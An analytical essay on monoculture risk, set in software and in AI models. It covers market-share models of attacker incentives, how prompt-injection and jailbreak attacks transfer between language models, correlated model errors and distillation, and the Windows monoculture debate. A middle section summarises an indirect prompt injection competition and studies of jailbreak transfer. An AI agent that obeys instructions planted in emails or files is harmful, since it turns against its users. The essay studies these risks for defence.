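Estimates of the Mac's market share also varied. Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) cites sales figures of 9.7 per cent at the end of 2010 and web traffic figures of 11.7 to 17.6 per cent in several countries. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* put the share at roughly 7 per cent worldwide. In 2011 Computerwoche treated a new kit for building Mac malware as a sign that the 16 per cent prediction was coming true. A year later, Forbes described Flashback as having come early.

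Flashback may have had less to do with market share than with opportunity, since it used a Java flaw that Oracle had fixed in January but Apple didn't fix until April. The experts Scientific American interviewed also stressed that criminals had skills, tools and marketplaces built around Windows, and wouldn't abandon them as soon as Macs became the more rewarding target.

The model is better at explaining why attackers leave small platforms alone. Fortune (2011) reported that one security firm saw one or two attacks on Macs a week, compared with tens of thousands a day on Windows. If attackers had spread their efforts in proportion to market share, Macs would have suffered thousands of attacks a day. But the model also predicts that every attacker will switch to Macs once the threshold has passed, and that didn't happen. MacDailyNews (2015) quotes the analyst Rich Mogull, who estimated that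 all the Mac malware ever seen amounted to less than an hour's worth of Windows malware. The Mac's protection did not last, however. *Characterizing TTPs in the macOS Threat Landscape* (Lastanao Miró, Carrillo-Mondéjar and Rodríguez, 2026) analyses 57,636 samples of Mac malware and calls the idea of a malware-free Mac obsolete.

### When users can switch too

O'Donnell took market shares as given. Attacks can only keep rivals alive if users move away from the platform under attack, and Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, adds that step. Platform 1 has share s and stops an attack with probability p, while platform 2 has share 1 − s and stops one with probability q. Users also like large platforms, which attract more software, so platform 1 is worth s/(1 − s) to each user and platform 2 is worth (1 − s)/s, unless an attack succeeds. Attackers are indifferent between the two when

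(1 − p)s² = (1 − q)(1 − s)², which gives s/(1 − s) = √[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

A platform's market share is squared because Arce counts it both as the chance that a user is on the platform and as the reward for breaking into it. Two equally secure platforms each get half the market. A platform that lets through a quarter as many attacks as its rival gets twice as many users.

This split requires users to prefer whichever platform isn't under attack, and sometimes they won't. With O'Donnell's figures, an 80 per cent defence on one platform and none on the other, the formula gives the defended platform 69 per cent of users. At that share, the defended platform is worth about 1.8 to each user even under attack, while the other is worth about 0.45 when not under attack, so everyone would join the defended one.

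The split may also be unstable. If one platform gains a few users by chance, its larger size attracts more. The market can return to the split only if attackers notice the change and switch targets before those additional users join.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

Most Windows malware won't run on a Mac, whereas a trick that fools one language model may well fool another. Let t be the transfer, the chance that an attack made for one type also works on the other. An attack built for a type with share s then reaches, on average,

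s + t(1 − s)

of the population. The figures below are only an illustration. They assume that an attack always works on the type it was built for and that transfer is the same in both directions.

| Transfer t | Reach of an attack on a type with share 0.8 | Reach of an attack on a type with share 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the common type lets the attacker reach almost three times as many users at t = 0.1, but makes little difference at t = 0.9.

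The protection users get from choosing a rare model depends on t, the fraction of attacks on the common model that also work on the rare one. Suppose such attacks cost the average user of the common model $10 a year. A user of the rare model saves $9 of that if t is 0.1, but only $1 if t is 0.9. In the second case, the common model needs to be only slightly better in other ways to attract that user, so rarity gives too little protection to keep people using the rare model.

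However, transfer doesn't change O'Donnell's threshold. If t is the same in both directions, his condition becomes (1 − d)f(1 − t) = (1 − f)(1 − t), and the factor (1 − t) cancels unless t is exactly 1. Attackers still turn to the minority at the same share, but they gain less by switching.

### How often attacks transfer

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement, from a competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agents had to read. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two others. The attacks worked 2.5 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B.

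How often an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first fooled and which model it was then tried on. The 44 attacks that had fooled Opus, the hardest target, worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had fooled Qwen worked on Opus. The transfer rates from Opus are high, given that attacks often failed even when the organisers repeated them on the same model. They may be somewhat inflated, because participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another.

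A single value of t for both directions is therefore too simple. If most people used Opus and a few used Qwen, the Qwen users would gain little from being rare, since many attacks built for Opus would also work on Qwen. If most people used Qwen, the Opus users would escape nearly all the attacks built for Qwen. But they would escape because Opus is hard to fool, which would protect them just as well if Opus were common.

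Smaller studies of older models have found transfer rates from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026), attacks that made models write insecure code transferred 95 to 100 per cent of the time between open models and 65 to 82 per cent of the time from open to commercial ones. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average of only 11 per cent for two automated methods. But one of them worked more often on GPT-4 (17 per cent) than on Llama-2 (9 per cent), so the low average partly reflects weak attacks and is a less useful measure of how different the models are.

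Whether rarity protects an agent could also depend on the kind of attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks altering the images a model receives worked about as well on other models as on the original. Attacks altering the model's internal representation of those images failed on other models, even ones with identical architecture.

### Shared lineage

Models with related training seem to share more weaknesses. Among the competition's attacks on other models, only those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus more than 10 per cent of the time. Attacks on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked 1 to 5 per cent of the time. Related training may not be the whole reason, since Sonnet was also the second-hardest model to fool.

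Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested more directly whether jailbreaks transfer better between similar models, using 20 open models from three families. They measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts, then checked how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones, so choosing dissimilar models does not guarantee protection against transferred attacks.

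Angell and colleagues also made models more similar by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In three pairs from different families, they trained a student model only on its teacher's answers to harmless questions. The two became more alike, and attacks that worked on the student then worked on the teacher more often. Because this experiment changed the training directly, it is stronger evidence that similarity helps attacks transfer than the correlation across the 380 pairings of the 20 models.

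In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many different attacks it took to break every model in a group. They repeated the count after training the whole group on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
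|---|---|---|---|
| eight models from five developers | 5.4 attacks | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.3 attacks | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Both groups still had all their models at the end, but by then an average of fewer than two attacks could break all six in the second group. The models had different names but shared weaknesses, as the corn hybrids of 1970 did.

The extra training may have caused some of the drop simply by weakening each model's safeguards. In a third group, of ten small models, individual resistance to attack fell by 5.3 per cent, while the number of attacks needed to break 85 per cent of the group fell by 15 per cent. Weaker safeguards therefore probably explain only part of the change. Training each model on a different teacher would be a good way to separate the effect of weaker safeguards from that of a shared teacher.

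*One Leak Away* (2025) confirms that weaknesses also pass from a base model to the models that developers build on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces 16,977 models with known security problems to more than 5,000 code repositories and to further models derived from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that even models with separate origins may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

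### Rare or just new

A new model may resist attacks because it is rare or, as in Brisson's examples, only because it is new. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010), a study of 700 releases of 38 popular software programs, suggests that newness matters by itself. In 62 per cent of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second, although one would expect people to find the easiest flaws soon after a release. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days.

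These were some of the most widely used programs in the world, so long-term rarity can't explain the grace period, though a new version has few users in its first weeks, which may account for a little of it. Clark and colleagues attributed the grace period to attackers' unfamiliarity with the code, and found that it was shorter when a release reused old code. A new AI model built on a familiar base might likewise have a shorter grace period than one trained from scratch.

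The agent competition offers weak evidence that a model is safer when attackers haven't practised on it. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't among the original 13 models, and the rerun attacks worked on it 16 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the models under random names, so popularity can't explain the gap. But the other late addition, a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first, didn't benefit from being new. Attacks worked on it 35 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for the reasoning version that participants had attacked. Gemini 3 Pro may simply be harder to fool, and only a round of attacks designed for it could settle that.

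### When attacks become cheap

The argument that rarity protects a model assumes that attackers have to choose between targets. Under Carlini and colleagues' equation they don't, because any target is worth attacking if its users bring in more than the attack costs. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop and each victim yields $1. A model with 1 per cent of a market of 100 million users has a million potential victims, so it is well worth attacking despite its small share. A shortage of skilled people has protected such targets, because those people spend their time where it pays best.

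AI can supply that labour. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for $270. It flagged 54, and the researchers confirmed weaknesses in 19, three of them serious. They judged that such attacks still cost too much to be profitable, but that was in early 2025, with a model that is now old.

Attackers seldom examine little-used software, but it may be easy to attack because security researchers seldom examine it either. The researcher Charlie Miller, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the Mac "safer, but less secure" and compared it to a farmhouse in the country with no locks. Users of a rare AI model could be in the same position if its developer has relied on obscurity for protection.

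Cheap attacks also raise the standard that defences have to meet. In a model by Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, attacking a defended target stops paying once the defence succeeds with a probability above

1 − (cost of the attack)/(benefit if it succeeds).

A model's share of users doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters if the attacker's benefit grows with the number of users. Suppose an attack costs 5 per cent of what it would earn if everyone used the same model. A model with an 80 per cent share has to stop about 94 per cent of attacks to deter attackers, while one with a 20 per cent share has to stop only 75 per cent. If the cost falls to 0.1 per cent, the figures rise to 99.9 and 99.5 per cent, so the rare model needs almost as strong a defence as the common one.

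Variety still forces an attacker to do more work. If breaking every model in a group takes four attacks instead of one, it costs roughly four times as much. That increase is a serious obstacle at $100,000 per attack but trivial at $100. Even when attacks are cheap, each one breaks only part of the group, so defenders have a chance to respond before the next, unless the attacker launches all four at once.

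## Whether different models fail on different cases

AI agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. A model may misread a certain kind of invoice, or an update may break how it uses a calendar, and then every agent running on that model goes wrong at once. Because no attacker is targeting the most common model, being rare gives a model no advantage. But if different models fail on different cases, the number of models in use still affects how large the losses are.

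### Rarer disasters, more frequent losses

Suppose a population of agents is split equally among k types. Each month, each type has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, and a failure takes out every agent of that type. The average monthly loss is 10 per cent of agents however many types there are, but with more types, each failure takes out a smaller share of the population.

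| Types | Average loss | Chance of losing all agents | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing at least a quarter | Chance of any loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 34% | 34% |
| 10 | 10% | almost 0 | 0.2% | 7% | 65% |

With four types, losing every agent is a thousand times less likely than with one. But the chance of losing at least a quarter of the agents rises from 10 to 34 per cent, because the failure of any one type is enough. With ten types, that chance drops to 7 per cent, because at least three types would have to fail in the same month.

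Whether this is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the size of the loss. If twice the loss does twice the harm, the number of types doesn't change the average harm. If harm grows with the square of the loss, as it might when the surviving agents are swamped with the failed agents' work, four types cut the average harm by about two-thirds. If a single failure is enough to ruin everyone, more types are worse. For example, if all the agents hold passwords to the same customer database and any agent that fails leaks them, going from one type to ten raises the risk of a leak from 10 to 65 per cent.

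### Models that give the same wrong answer

All of these figures assume that models fail independently, and the best-known evidence against that assumption comes from multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

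Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, which gives advice on AI governance, cites the 60 per cent figure in a warning that several agents may agree only because they are all wrong in the same way. That is a fair use of the figure, since a checker that makes the same mistake as the agent it checks will confirm the mistake. But the figure doesn't measure how often models fail together, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

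Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often models fail together, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. Suppose a company sends each question to several models and picks one of their answers, by a vote or some other rule. If β is the fraction of questions that every model gets wrong, the company's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, because no rule can pick a right answer that no model gave. Chen calls this limit the co-failure ceiling.

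| Task | Questions | All models wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (67 models) | 330 | 5.2% | 3.0 to 8.1% |
| Programming (18 models) | 63 | 7.9% | 2.6 to 17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0% | 0 to 3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 12.7% | 6.2 to 22.0% |

The free-response science questions came from the same exam as the multiple-choice ones, with the options removed. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models each guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would miss is about one in three million. Multiple-choice exams, which supply most of the evidence on shared errors, may therefore understate joint failure in the open-ended work that agents do. However, the counts are small, with only 17 mathematics questions that every model got wrong. A few mistakes in the answer key would change the result noticeably,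 because an error in the key marks every correct answer wrong.

If the 67 models had failed independently, they would almost never have all missed the same mathematics question. For a more demanding comparison, Chen used the measured correlation between every pair of models to calculate how often all 67 should fail together. The result was 2.3 per cent, less than half the observed rate.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, three models might each get half the questions wrong. If they fail independently, all three are wrong on 12.5 per cent of questions. If the third fails exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, the failures of any two models are still uncorrelated, but all three are wrong on 25 per cent of questions. If the third instead fails when exactly one of the first two does, the pairs are again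 uncorrelated, but the three never fail together. A company that wants to know how often its models will all fail therefore has to count the cases where they all do.

### Hard questions or shared weaknesses

Joint failure doesn't show that models resemble one another. Even human experts with nothing in common could fail together, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and every model fails on 80 per cent of the hard cases and about 2 per cent of the rest, or about 10 per cent overall. Suppose also that the models fail independently among cases of equal difficulty. Four such models would all fail on 4.1 per cent of cases, about 400 times the 0.01 per cent in the first table.

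The reason models fail together affects the remedy, though not the immediate loss. Replacing one of the four models with an unrelated one won't help if an invoice is illegible, but it would help if all four had learned the same error from the same training data. It also matters whether many agents meet the hard case at once. Illegible invoices turn up one at a time and cause small, steady losses, whereas a confusing new tax form could make every bookkeeping agent fail in the same week. Exam scores show which cases models fail on together, but not when those cases will arrive.

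Accurate models often agree by chance, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adjusted for accuracy when measuring similarity in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If they match in this way on 91 per cent, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement and score 0.5. Their measure, CAPA, follows this logic but also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly. More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure too.

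Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, asked how much of this similarity is due to question difficulty. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA score was 0.498. Zinner used item response theory, a statistical method from exam research, to estimate how hard each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones. After accounting for both, the median correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the joint failure was consistent with shared difficulty, and that high agreement alone is not evidence of a hidden monoculture.

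The conclusion is reasonable, but the two numbers make the contrast look larger than it is. They are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much of the models' agreement is due to question difficulty. Only about 4 per cent of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. Estimating difficulty from the models' own answers can also hide similarity. If every model misses a question, it gets a high difficulty rating, so the shared failure is expected and doesn't count as similarity.

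Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how serious that problem can be. (Garg also worked on the study that produced the 60 per cent figure.) When they accounted for question difficulty on the same leaderboard, most of the apparent similarity vanished, and some correlations turned slightly negative. But when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those also looked unrelated, which is implausible for models from one company. The similarity emerged only as they added other companies' models, which revealed that some "hard" questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's. The same thing happened with 40 simple income predictors they had built with a single method. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

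Such a test would have missed the shared weakness of Texas corn in 1970. A plant pathologist who sampled only hybrids with the Texas cytoplasm would have found that race T harmed all of them, and could have concluded that the disease was severe in all corn. Only a comparison with normal corn would have shown that the Texas cytoplasm made the hybrids vulnerable.

Jo and colleagues leave open whether the models on the first leaderboard form a monoculture. The models on the second leaderboard were more varied and fell into two clusters, which seemed to follow who had built them and what they were built from. Differences in accuracy and subject knowledge didn't account for the clusters, so Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture on the second leaderboard.

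Other studies have found a little similarity between models' errors beyond what question difficulty explains. When Zinner gave 1,500 new questions to ten deployed models, a small positive dependence remained between models from different families (0.068, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093). The groups of models that failed together barely matched their developers, so the number of vendors is a poor measure of the number of independent models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one very small model. The remaining structure was marginal and came partly from two pairs of near-duplicate models.

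Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, report a much stronger result. Forty-seven people compared ten models' answers to 62 questions with reference answers. Eight of the models departed from the references on much the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.84 even after adjusting for difficulty. Claude and Gemini resembled neither the eight nor each other. But a correct answer can still differ from the reference, so the eight may share a way of answering rather than a set of errors.

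Difficulty may also help explain why better models make more similar mistakes. A weak model misses many easy questions for reasons that other models don't share. As models improve, they get those questions right, and more of their remaining errors fall on questions that are hardest for all models or that have a tempting wrong option. Some convergence would therefore occur even if developers shared no data or methods.

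### Common data, common methods and copied answers

Developers do have a lot in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro suggests overlapping internet data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but couldn't separate them. Part of the correlation comes from defining an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If three sensible forecasters all give an event a 20 per cent chance and it happens, all three are off by 0.8, even if they have nothing else in common.

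The evidence on distillation is better because researchers can run experiments. To test whether a mistake would spread, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained "teacher" models to end a list of eight items one item early about 20 per cent of the time. The "student" models almost never made this mistake before training on text that the teachers had written, but afterwards they made it about as often as their teachers.

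In a newer method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every word or piece of a word. Li and colleagues compared two versions. One pushes the student towards whatever the teacher would have written, which raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. The other scales each correction by how likely the student was to write that word, so a mistake the student almost never makes gets almost no reinforcement. With this version, the error rate rose by less than 0.05 points.

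This delays the mistake but doesn't reliably block it. With five times as much training, one student model picked it up in three of eight runs. Versions of that model that already made the mistake in about one output in 900 picked it up within the original 42 steps. A weakness that two models share only slightly can therefore become serious in both. Some tests would miss the inherited mistake, because it often didn't appear when the student always wrote its most likely next word.

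Habits can spread in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, studied 18 models on customer-service tasks. Every agent that cancels a flight has to use the cancellation tool, so that step can't help identify where the agent came from. But only some agents look up the booking first to double-check it. In such optional habits, models from the same family were 5.9 percentage points more alike than models from different families.

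A reasoning version of Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's choice of optional tools slightly more closely than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did. This doesn't prove that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, but in a controlled experiment such training, called distillation, made a student model's habits more like its teacher's and less like those of a model that hadn't taught it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites similar evidence that students keep recognisable traces of their teachers, and warns that agreement between models may be inherited. These findings don't measure how often distillation makes deployed agents fail together, but shared teachers have been shown to leave groups of models open to the same attacks.

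Models with no training in common can still fail together if they receive the same bad information. Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, gave eight deployed models records with planted errors to repair. Either all eight received the same error, or each received one drawn at random from the same pool. The average failure rate was similar, at 59.9 per cent with shared errors and 59.2 per cent with separate ones. But all eight models failed on 7.0 per cent of the records with shared errors, compared with 4.6 per cent of those with separate errors. The result is provisional because the study didn't meet all of its own criteria for a confirmed finding.

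### When trading agents sell together

In a financial market, agents that make the same mistake also make it worse for one another, because each sale lowers the price for the rest. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They isolated the part of each model's trades that was not explained by the gap between a stock's price and its true value. These parts were correlated between models, so, as with the agents that shared a server, they would not average out completely. Even with an unlimited number of models, about half of a single model's variance would remain. The correlation was higher among more capable models. Having the same provider made no detectable difference, though with only 21 pairs of models, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

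Similar behaviour among models isn't always harmful. In a simulated market for one stock, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model read commentary falsely claiming that the stated fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, pricing errors grew to between five and seven times the baseline.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve, argue mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when many agents share a model, they create a risk that doesn't shrink as more agents are added. One possible remedy is to spread the agents over more models, which Kohli (2026) tested in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* by simulating AI agents that manage people's savings. The agents trade 20 large American stocks, with price movements resampled from 1990 to 2022. Each agent uses one provider's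 model to assess the stocks, but some also follow automatic safety rules. Half of the agents cut their holdings when the market becomes volatile, and 30 per cent halve them once a client's savings have dropped 15 per cent from their peak.

Kohli first calculated how varied the agents' opinions would be. With a very large number of clients, the agents are equivalent to

1 / {(1 − h)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]}

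independent investors. Here h is the fraction of the variation in opinions that is specific to the client, ρ is the fraction of the rest that all providers share, and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. In September 2026 one company had 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66. With h assumed to be 0.4 and ρ set at 0.48, from the measurements by Ross and colleagues, millions of agents are equivalent to about two investors. Even a limitless number of equal providers would raise this only to 3.5.

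Yet concentration didn't increase selling across the whole market. Kohli found that when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, they caused a market-wide fall of more than 0.6 per cent in only one five-day period in a hundred. When they managed 15 per cent, that threshold rose to 2.2 per cent. Replacing the actual market shares with ten equal providers had no detectable effect on the threshold. Agents' opinions mostly move money between stocks, whereas their safety rules make them sell everything at once, whichever model they use. Varying the settings of those rules from agent to agent cut the falls by about half, and combining that with slower trading and a limit on daily volume cut them by 63 per cent.

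Concentration did matter when bad information reached a single provider. The market fell by 1.05 per cent if that provider served 80 per cent of agents, and by 0.19 per cent if it was one of ten equal providers. As with independent failures, having more providers limits the worst case but not the average loss. If each provider is equally likely to be compromised, ten chances of a 0.19 per cent fall add up to more than one chance of a 1.05 per cent fall. When the bad information reached every provider, the market fell by 1.2 to 1.3 per cent however many providers there were.

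Kohli also concludes that concentration makes agents crowd into and out of the same individual stocks, but the simulations support this only weakly. Switching to ten equal providers did not clearly change this crowding under normal conditions, and reduced it by about 5 per cent, give or take 3, when agents acted on strong opinions. Making opinions more specific to each client reduced it by 15 per cent.

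The finding that more providers don't prevent market-wide selling depends on how Kohli built the agents, which follow fixed rules instead of running on language models. An agent's provider has no influence on its safety rules. If real models chose those rules, changing providers would change the rules too, and a market dominated by one model could see much more selling at once.

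## How software monocultures differ from biological ones

In *CyberInsecurity*, the security experts Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that countries should avoid depending on one operating system for the same reason that farmers avoid depending on one crop. At the time, Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers. The comparison has limits, because a company can repair or withdraw software in ways a farmer can't with a field of corn. Some of the differences make a software monoculture safer than a biological one, and others make it more dangerous.

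### The argument over Windows

Geer and colleagues worried more about ordinary computers than about unique, indispensable ones, such as those that handle emergency calls, because a government can concentrate its defences on the indispensable ones. Among ordinary computers, they feared what they called cascade failure, in which each computer that an attack takes over goes on to attack others. The attack spreads easily when the computers are all alike, and spare computers don't help if they have the same weaknesses.

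They doubted that patches would solve the problem. In very complex software, fixing one flaw tends to create another, and Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days, faster than most users could keep up with. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch for the flaw it used was already six months old.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" called on governments to make Microsoft publish the specifications that rivals needed to build compatible products, and agree future standards with other companies. It also proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50 per cent of the computers in a critical industry or a government, which it said would "moot monoculture risk".

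The cap would help less than that suggests. Suppose each infected computer would infect 20 others if all of them ran Windows. If only half do, it infects 10, and the outbreak still reaches nearly every Windows computer. The cap would protect the other half, but preventing the outbreak would require the share running Windows to fall below 5 per cent.

The report, published by a trade group that had long opposed Microsoft, caused a row. Geer's employer, which did business with Microsoft, parted with him a day after it came out, according to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*. In the same article, the analyst Michael Gartenberg replied that any popular operating system attracts attackers, and that a company running several would have to deal with the flaws of them all. Geer agreed that popular systems attract attackers, and said that a world of nothing but Linux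 would be "just as bad". He objected to uniformity. Even if two systems have equally many flaws, the same attack is unlikely to work on both.

Other critics thought variety was too expensive or impractical. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to save money, even though a design fault could ground every plane. Carroll (2003), in *CCIA Microsoft report*, argued that uniform systems are easier to patch thoroughly. Bradner (2004) accepted that an organisation running ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one flaw, but doubted that anyone could find more than three.

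The US Air Force faced the choice in practice when it planned to put almost identical software on all its desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop about the plan that he and Ken Birman, a fellow computer scientist at Cornell University, had organised. They found that the effect of uniformity depends on the kind of attack:

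| What the attack exploits | Effect of uniformity |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in how someone has set up a computer | Helps, because experts can get one configuration right and copy it |
| Flaws in the software itself | Hurts, because every computer has the same flaw |
| Trust between computers on a network | Helps, because in a varied network the attacker can enter through the weakest machine |

They advised the Air Force to go ahead because they believed, without data to confirm it, that attackers most often got in through set-up mistakes. They also advised it to vary the copies automatically, since attackers would turn to flaws in the software once the set-up mistakes were fixed. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, again recommended combining a monoculture with automatic variation.

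A company that deploys AI agents can check the permissions of one model more carefully than those of ten, but a trick that fools one copy of a model may fool them all. If agents running different models obey one another's messages, the model that is easiest to trick endangers the rest.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report (and is not the Schneider of the workshop), later qualified its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still called monocultures dangerous but named three flaws in the original analysis. First, it underestimated the cost of diversity. Second, it overestimated how much diversity two or three products provide; South American farmers, by comparison, grow hundreds of kinds of potato. Third, it ignored the differences between computers that run the same software. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion potential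 targets, partly because many had updated antivirus software or sat behind firewalls. Storm is an imperfect example because it spread mostly through emails that people had to open, and some people avoided infection by being careful.

### Repairs and bad updates

The main differences between living populations and software don't all point the same way.

| | Living populations | Software | A software monoculture is |
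|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Farmers wait for new seed | The vendor can send a fix to every copy | safer, if owners install it |
| Undoing a mistake | Nobody can restore last month's plants | The vendor can bring back an earlier version | safer |
| Spending on defence | A plant gains no resistance by being common | Income from more users can pay for more security work | safer, if the vendor spends it that way |
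| New variation | Mutation keeps producing it | Somebody has to make it | more dangerous |
| Updates | No single change reaches every plant | One bad update can break every copy | more dangerous |
| Immunity | Each individual has its own | One company controls every copy's defences | safer or more dangerous, depending on the company |

Fast repair can make a uniform population better off on average even though it is more fragile. Suppose every product has one serious flaw a year. If everyone uses the same product, one large security team might fix the flaw in two days. If four products split the market equally and each has a team a quarter of the size, each fix might take eight days, so the average computer is exposed for eight days a year instead of two. But in the uniform population every computer is exposed at once, while in the mixed one usually no more than a quarter are.

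A growing defence budget can also cancel the advantage of being rare. What attackers can earn from a product depends on its share of users multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds. If the vendor's security spending rises in proportion to that share, and each doubling of spending halves the chance of success, attackers gain nothing by choosing the most popular product. It is unclear whether Microsoft's spending ever had that much effect, but Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) noted that the company had come to take security seriously since the original debate.

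The worst known failure of central updating was caused by a faulty update, not an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent the update to its software for Windows, and computers that installed it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the harm was out of proportion to their number. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

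Central repair works only if the failed machines can still receive the fix. Withdrawing the CrowdStrike update did little for computers that had already crashed, because many could not stay running long enough to receive a correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand, and according to CrowdStrike it took six days to get 97 per cent of its Windows installations back online.

Vendors can limit such accidents by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the computers it eventually crashed, and stopped there, it would have crashed 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. But when an urgent security fix is released in stages, the computers still waiting for it remain exposed, often just after its publication has shown attackers where the flaw is.

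### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. Flaws in such widely used software looked like the disaster that Geer and colleagues had predicted.

*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), by The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The security team needed a consensus and kept stalling. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources. PHP is free, so having more users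 doesn't automatically bring in more money for security work.

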